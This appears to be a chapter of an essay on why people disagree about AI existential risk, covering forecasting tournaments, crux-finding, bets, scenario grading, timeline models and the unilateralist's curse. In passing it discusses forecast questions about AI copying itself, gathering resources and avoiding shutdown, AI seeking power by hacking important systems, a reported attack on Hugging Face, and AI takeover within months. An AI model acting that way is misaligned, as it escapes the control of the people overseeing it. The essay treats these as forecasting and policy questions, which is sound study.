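In 2023 Hanson recorded a series of conversations about AI risk with people who were more worried than he was, including Zvi Mowshowitz. He came away thinking that the best single explanation of their disagreement was how strongly each person saw AI as "them" rather than "us". Hanson regards future AIs as humanity's descendants, whose values will differ from ours much as ours differ from those of our distant ancestors. His critics replied that he had misread them. They fear that AI will have nothing worth calling values, or values far stranger than any human's. That is a prediction about AI, but Hanson would also accept some futures that they would call a catastrophe, and no evidence about AI would resolve that part of the disagreement.

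### The Persuasion Tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, recorded participants' estimates before and after they argued. Nobody does this for public debaters, who also have reputations to protect. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over the next year or two. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' reasoning. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

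The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant events they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk.

After months of this, neither group had persuaded the other much about AI. In Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on FRI's next project, the tournament's median estimates for the year 2100 are:

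| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The organisers noticed that the people most worried about AI held extreme views about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried others were. One possible reason is that people look harder for evidence that supports their beliefs when no result could soon prove them wrong. But someone who expects danger only from much more capable AI would also make ordinary short-term forecasts, so the pattern does not show that the worried group was biased.

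Short-term accuracy has not shown which group to trust either. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress on some questions. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

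### Eight weeks with 22 people

Critics of the tournament said participants had too little time for AI and that the experts included few people who could make the strongest case for worry. FRI therefore ran an adversarial collaboration from April to May 2023. In this kind of study, people who disagree work together to design ways to find and test the source of their disagreement.

FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

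The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most attended sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Each participant had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, much as in double crux.

The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. This narrowed the gap between the medians by about a fifth, but little of the change came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent.

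People who take part in adversarial collaborations in other fields often report more change in their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars in which about 34 per cent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. But those scholars could usually run an experiment on the question that divided them, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

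### The cruxes they found

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event it described was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate how much to expect each answer to narrow the gap between the two sides.

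The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. FRI illustrates its value with two participants under false names. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9, so they started 22.7 points apart. If the answer was yes, they would be about 30.3 points apart, because Yael's estimate would rise much more than Blake's. If it was no, Yael would relax and the gap would shrink to 19.2. FRI combined their forecasts into a 22 per cent chance of a yes. The expected gap is then:

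**0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6**

So the best crux would be expected to reduce their disagreement by about 1 point, or 5 per cent, mainly if nothing alarming happened.

An alarming result would still raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent, while the median concerned participant's would stay at about 25 per cent. The concerned estimate would then be 25 times the sceptical one instead of 250 times, but the two would remain 24 percentage points apart.

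Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The typical participant in either group would not change their estimate at all after learning that the American economy had grown by 4 per cent a year, or that the government required companies to test AI before release.

Apart from the METR question, participants gave most weight to whether people they already trusted changed their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't move. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group treated its own experts as the better judges, which makes it hard to apply Elga's advice to give a peer's view equal weight. Relying on trusted people can be sensible, since they may have learned something new,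 but it also means one group can change its mind without giving the other any reason to do the same.

### Why the gap stayed open

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two sides disagreed. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its account of the other side's case largely matched what that side wrote. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for scepticism and companies' incentives to be careless as an argument for concern. This check is weaker than Caplan's test, because the researchers judged the match themselves instead of asking each group whether it accepted the other's summary. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

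Another explanation is that the cruxes resolve too early to say much about 2100, while the events that would settle the matter come too late to help. The participants' longer forecasts give this some support. FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which also included the death of half of humanity and a severe fall in well-being. The median answers were:

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
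| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The periods do not add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' long-term worries about AI as one of the project's most thought-provoking results. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

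Some of the gap also depends on how disaster is defined. The concerned group's final median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but for the wider set of outcomes before 2100 it was less than five times as high. The sceptics thought serious harm from AI this century was unlikely, but far more likely than an existential catastrophe. FRI's definition of existential catastrophe, extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, is also narrower than Bostrom's. It would exclude a rich world in which AI had taken over every important decision from humans.

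Probability theory also limits how far forecasters can expect a crux to move them. A consistent forecaster cannot expect to become more worried on average, since they should then be more worried already. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore give at most a one in ten chance of moving to 1 per cent. Any crux will look weak to a person who is already nearly certain, even if the answer would shock them.

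Rosenberg and colleagues also think the groups had different general outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The tournament offers some independent support, because its experts gave higher odds than its superforecasters did for every kind of extinction, including from nuclear war and engineered disease. But the difference was much larger for AI, so a gloomy temperament can't be the whole explanation. "Outlook" is also a convenient label for any disagreement the other explanations don't account for. FRI could learn more by questioning the same 22 people again after the attack on Hugging Face, since the sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous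 AI would move them more than theory.

### When everyone is worried

These results do little to explain why Ann and Ben disagree, because FRI brought together worried people and sceptics and asked them how likely a catastrophe was, but not whether to halt AI or build it carefully. There seems to be no comparable study of people who all fear AI.

The concerned group's first estimates ranged from 4 to 65 per cent, and its members disagreed about what a yes to the METR question would mean. Some would become more worried because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner, while others would become less worried because evaluators would have caught the danger in time. Supporters of the late-failure and catch-and-fix models similarly draw opposite conclusions from the Hugging Face attack.

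The group also thought that either of Ann and Ben's preferred routes would help if it worked. Its median estimate would fall to 2 per cent if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, and to 9 per cent if governments enforced an international pause of at least six months. It gave each event only a 5 per cent chance. The 9 per cent doesn't measure the effect of the pause alone, because a world whose governments could agree on one would probably be safer in other ways too.

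The closest thing to a structured exchange among worried people may be the response to a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated each one, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

- It becomes possible to build AI that can plan and act powerfully (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Making it safe is much harder than making something dangerous but attractive (40%).
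- Some systems seek power and do great damage (65%).
- The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. Raising the third, fourth and fifth steps to 80 per cent each would bring the total to about 25 per cent. Moderate differences at several steps can therefore produce a large difference in the total.

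Lifland told the researcher Ozzie Gooen that he and a colleague spent at least two months working through the report and its reviews, at first in sessions of about an hour and a half, three or four times a week. Lifland put the chance of the same kind of catastrophe at 30 per cent. He recalled that Soares's estimate was above 70 and Kokotajlo's between 70 and 80, and that Carlsmith later raised his to more than 10. Lifland thinks the numbers matter less than the clearer arguments that come from building on a shared framework. Gooen remarked that many decisions would be the same at 10 per cent as at 90. The decision to work on AI safety is one of them, but the choice between a halt and careful building does depend on the estimate.

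Even two people who know the arguments well can miss each other's cruxes. In the comments on *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, the author and a commenter argued about whether an AI that only follows instructions would be much easier to align than one that must act on all of humanity's values. After one question and one long reply, the commenter realised he didn't know whether the author meant instruction-following to solve what the commenter considered the hard part, or how much the author's case depended on it. The author answered that it was "a pretty big crux", and they discussed having a phone call.

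A study of people like Ann and Ben would also need to ask about combinations of events, and FRI did not ask about these. Researchers who asked Ben about alignment and treaties separately would conclude that neither mattered to his choice, even though the two together would reverse it.

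## Testing strategies with bets, forecasts and models

Once people know which claims divide them, they can look for events that would test those claims, though few events do. A test helps Ann and Ben choose between halting AI and building it carefully only if they expect different results, they learn the result before they have to act, and at least one possible result could change what one of them would do.

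It is surprisingly hard to find events that two sides predict differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But someone can also expect human-level AI to come late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Such a person might predict the same score as someone who expects human-level AI early, and the result would not show which of them was right.

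### How much a test is worth

The value of information is how much a person can expect to gain by learning something before deciding. Suppose a good future is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and halting 0.55. Building is worth 0.8 if alignment is tractable and 0.2 if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Building is then worth 0.5 on average, so someone who has to choose now should halt.

A test of whether alignment is tractable could improve on that:

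| Test | After a good result | After a bad result | Average | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.55 | – |
| Always right | Build (0.80) | Halt (0.55) | 0.675 | 0.125 |
| Right 70% of the time | Build (0.62) | Halt (0.55) | 0.585 | 0.035 |
| Right 55% of the time | Halt (0.55) | Halt (0.55) | 0.55 | 0 |

In the third row, a good result means a 70 per cent chance that alignment is tractable, so building is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. In the last row, a good result raises the value of building only to 0.53, so the person halts whatever the result. With these numbers, a test is worthless unless it is right more than about 58 per cent of the time.

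Waiting for a result can also do harm, because a rival may gain ground in the meantime. If the resulting loss would be more than 0.035, it would be better to halt without running the 70 per cent test.

The same test is less useful to people who are already confident. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that alignment is tractable would still build after a bad result from the 70 per cent test, and someone who is 90 per cent sure that it isn't would still halt after a good one. A single result would change the optimist's choice only if the test were right more than 87 per cent of the time, and the pessimist's only if it were right more than 93 per cent of the time. No existing alignment experiment is nearly that reliable as a guide to superintelligence. Experiments are therefore more likely to change the choices of undecided people, such as many legislators, than those of Yudkowsky or Amodei.

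### Finding better questions

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a systematic way to look for informative tests. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate significantly and were at least 10 per cent likely. Some events mattered only if an earlier one had happened, so each person's answers formed a branching tree.

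McCaslin and colleagues turned the events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers then ranked the questions by how much they expected each answer to change the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, so an event that would change those estimates a lot but will almost certainly never happen ranks low.

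They compared 13 of the questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

Even the best questions scored low, however. The top one was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3 per cent of the maximum possible, and the best popular question scored 0.28 per cent. The second-best new question was whether AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year. People would learn most if disasters like these happened, but they would much rather have the evidence beforehand.

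One question that the experts found informative was whether developers would have to try to disable an AI by 2050 because it had sought power, for example by hacking or infiltrating important systems. The attack on Hugging Face came close to this description 24 years before that date. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would, but the attack makes it possible to start now.

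The method would need one change to help people like Ann and Ben. Its scores measure changes in beliefs about extinction, but a person's beliefs can change a lot without changing their choice of strategy. The interviewers could instead ask which events would make someone switch from building to halting. Trees suit this well because they can represent combinations of events. For Ben, the question about treaties belongs on the branch where alignment turns out to be hard. However, the interviews take a lot of work, and eight forecasters are too few to support firm conclusions about which questions are best.

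### The Olympiad bet

In their 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one disagreement precise enough to bet on. It was about whether an AI would, by 2025, reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition in which school students solve six hard problems. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms.

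Christiano treated the two figures as a bet for credibility. If an AI won gold, observers who had trusted both men equally could give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability. If no AI did, Christiano would gain only about a tenth more weight than Yudkowsky, because he had given that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky had given it 84. Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

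OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A reader of Christiano's post later wrote that a prediction market on the question had resolved to "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

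Yudkowsky won, but the result is weak evidence about their main dispute. Christiano had warned that he was testing a hunch about a field he had never worked in. He thought the bet had little bearing on whether progress is smooth where many companies compete, because few people had invested in automated proof. Also, neither company's system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest. Christiano had given an AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, and had said he would change his mind less if one won gold without doing so.

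A commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed. Other people also made better forecasts than both of them. One reader reported finding the prediction market at 58 per cent and betting it down to 40, which was still two and a half times Yudkowsky's figure. By the time the bet was settled, another reader had "lost track" of which views of AI it was supposed to distinguish.

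The bet resolved clearly within four years, but neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had said that the result would change his view of what people should do about AI. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, so that Yudkowsky could risk being badly wrong. They found none that would clearly resolve in time.

### Grading a scenario

A detailed scenario contains many predictions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. They considered that the most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

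They graded the first year themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, they compared how far the world had moved with how far the scenario had expected it to move. Overall, progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The results varied a great deal:

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (72% at the start) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
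| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the measures. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the graders averaged by category instead. They also found an error in a graph they had originally published. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario.

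At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the leap to superintelligence would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. But in November 2026, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

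In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution therefore speeds up progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. AI's contribution to research was among the measures that lagged behind in the first grading. Less than three months before METR's report, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast, they gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. They all now expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

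Others were surprised too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace in similar terms.

METR's finding is much more relevant to what people should do than the Olympiad bet was. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes reactions to it, including a new warning from Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. But outsiders can't fully check the finding. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who distrusts either organisation therefore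 has less reason to change their mind than the people who saw all the evidence.

Strategies also depend on facts other than how fast AI advances. If AI automates its own development in 2027, plans that need years of preparation become harder to carry out, whether they involve new defences, brain implants or verification equipment. But Ann and Ben could agree that this will happen in 2027 and still disagree about how hard alignment is.

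### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did.

But adding a fixed correction to such forecasts would not be reliable, because the same forecasters can overestimate one measure and underestimate another. In a survey about 2025 that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters expected a year-end score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81. They also expected the leading companies' revenue to be about half of what it was.

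### Turning a policy into a delay

A model can show how a forecast depends on its assumptions, including assumptions about policy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces the AI Futures Project's model, which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automated coding and superintelligence. In this model, more computing power and better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

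To estimate a policy's effect, the project runs the model with and without the policy and measures how much later AI reaches each milestone when the policy is in force. Repeating this with many plausible sets of assumptions gives a range of delays. Lifland used this method to estimate that Amodei's 60 to 90 days would gain about two months.

Readers can run the model with their own assumptions, which can affect the result as much as the policy does. The project's best guess is that cutting the computing power available for AI research to a tenth would make the leap to superintelligence take six times as long, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected that leap to take about one year and Lifland about two, so the cut would add about five years on Kokotajlo's view and ten on Lifland's. Across the likely range, the added time runs from 2.5 years on Kokotajlo's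 view to 14 on Lifland's.

Ann and Ben could use such a model to separate two questions that people often argue about together. They could first agree on how much time a rule would gain, then ask whether alignment researchers could do enough in that time. The project can also compare rules before anyone adopts them. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. That is three times the longest waiting period Amodei proposes as a starting point.

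The model's recent record is a reason for caution. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the median of these futures, AI matched the best human researchers by February 2027, whereas simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They looked for the reasons the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Until they know why it was wrong, its estimates of delays are useful mainly for comparing policies. Ben also cannot use the model to predict whether China would keep a treaty.

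### Writing rival plans as scenarios

The model measures what a policy would do to the speed of AI, but a strategy also depends on how governments and companies react. The day after *AI 2040* appeared, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, called for its rivals to be written out in similar detail. He thinks other proposals stay so abstract that readers can't see their trade-offs, and that a plan nobody has worked through even once is more likely to contain hidden contradictions. He especially wants scenarios for:

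- Plan S, in versions that end the halt for different reasons, such as progress in alignment, reliable lie detectors, uploaded minds or enhanced intelligence
- strict regulation within the United States first, with an international deal later if it is still needed
- limits on countries' stocks of AI chips, modelled on arms control
- a single international project to build frontier AI, with everyone else kept well behind

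He also suggests rewriting Plan A to limit mainly computing power rather than algorithms, which would reduce the "dry tinder" that worries Davidson.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains how writing out a scenario can expose gaps in a strategy. Someone who recommends beating China to advanced AI has to decide what the United States does when it is a year ahead and China is racing to catch up. It could sabotage Chinese projects, share its AI or do nothing. Writers may also notice that a government in their story has an obvious reason to break an agreement. AI Futures Project found a flaw in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause at an early stage, but realised that the technology for verifying the agreement would not exist in time, so it added a crash programme to develop it.

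Scenarios for the other strategies would have awkward chapters too. In one for MIRI's treaty, decades from now, someone has to decide whether the enhanced researchers are right that their design is safe. In one for Anthropic's strategy, the company has used up its lead, its safety work is unfinished, and a rival is about to release a stronger model.

A bad plan can still have a plausible success story. The project compares such a story to a blueprint, which a builder should have to submit but which does not guarantee the contract. People also tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail. And because a story must follow one path, readers may argue about details that don't matter to the plan.

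Tabletop exercises reduce one of these problems by having different people play the American president, the Chinese government or the head of an AI company, each pursuing that role's goals. The person playing China can refuse to cooperate where a lone author could have China agree just to make the story work. The project used such exercises for both of its scenarios. But the players are guessing what real leaders would do, and a commenter on the essay doubts that leaders such as Trump reliably follow their country's interests. Planners can discover moves they missed by running a few games, but they can't learn from them how likely those moves are.

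### Why the decisive test comes too late

All these methods work better on intermediate events than on the final outcome, which is whether humanity's first superintelligence is safe. Humanity will find that out only once, and if the superintelligence is unsafe, bets on the outcome can't be settled because nobody will be left alive.

The sceptic can avoid the second problem by paying first. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is also a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, so someone who needed cash might accept it whatever they believed about AI.

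If the world built superintelligence carefully and all went well, that would still do little to settle whether Ben or Ann had been right. It would multiply the odds in favour of Ben's 80 per cent over Ann's 30 by about 2.7, only slightly more than the 2.3 from a single result of the 70 per cent test.

### Choosing before the results arrive

People therefore have to choose a strategy while they still disagree. One sensible response is to prefer plans that can survive a mistake. If a plan needs eight independent assumptions to be true and each is 80 per cent likely, it has a 17 per cent chance of success. With three independent measures that each have a 50 per cent chance of preventing disaster, the chance that at least one works is 88 per cent. Real measures often fail together, for example because governments ignore all of them, so the true chance would be lower.

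A plan should not depend on a particular timeline for AI. Mowshowitz thinks the chance that AI matches the best human researchers in 2027 is below 50 per cent, but not far below. He rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and plans that assume everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for steps that would be worth taking even if the danger turned out to be small. Their criteria include low costs or clear benefits in that case, no systematic disadvantage for cautious companies, and no new regulator that someone could easily misuse. Technology for verifying agreements, for example, would help Plan A, Plan S and the third step of Amodei's plan, and governments could develop it before choosing among them. But the recommendations also include extending the American lead over China, which Amodei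 would welcome and someone hoping for a treaty between equals might regret.

People can also agree in advance how to respond to particular evidence. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff into applying existing AI or making automated research safer. As with Buterin's warning signs, sceptics would give up little by accepting such a rule.

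These commitments need someone to measure the evidence promptly. After METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The measurement came after the event it was supposed to warn about. A better commitment would set its trigger well below the dangerous level, name an outside body to decide whether a company had reached it, and be hard to abandon, which Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was not.

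Until such commitments exist, each developer acts on its own judgement, which creates a further danger. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call it the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten well-meaning companies can each launch a superintelligence, and a launch by any one of them would be disastrous. Each company has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a launch is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

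The same arithmetic makes a voluntary halt fragile, because any one of the ten companies can break it by launching. It also applies when a government considers sabotaging a rival's data centres, or when a researcher decides whether to publish a discovery that could make AI both safer and more capable.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position disagree. The companies could pool their evidence before deciding, or each could take into account that it would be launching only because it was more optimistic than the rest. They could also agree to follow a vote. In the example, the chance that at least six of the ten wrongly favour a launch is less than 0.02 per cent. Voting would help much less if the companies all relied on the same flawed test.

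If one company really had made superintelligence safe, conformity would postpone the benefits while that company waited for the others to agree. Carla would give that loss more weight than Ann would. The other companies could still examine the evidence and change their minds later, but nobody could reverse a disastrous launch. The principle is also harder to apply to companies that gain from moving first, because they have a motive to ignore the vote. In that case, a binding rule would have to replace voluntary restraint.
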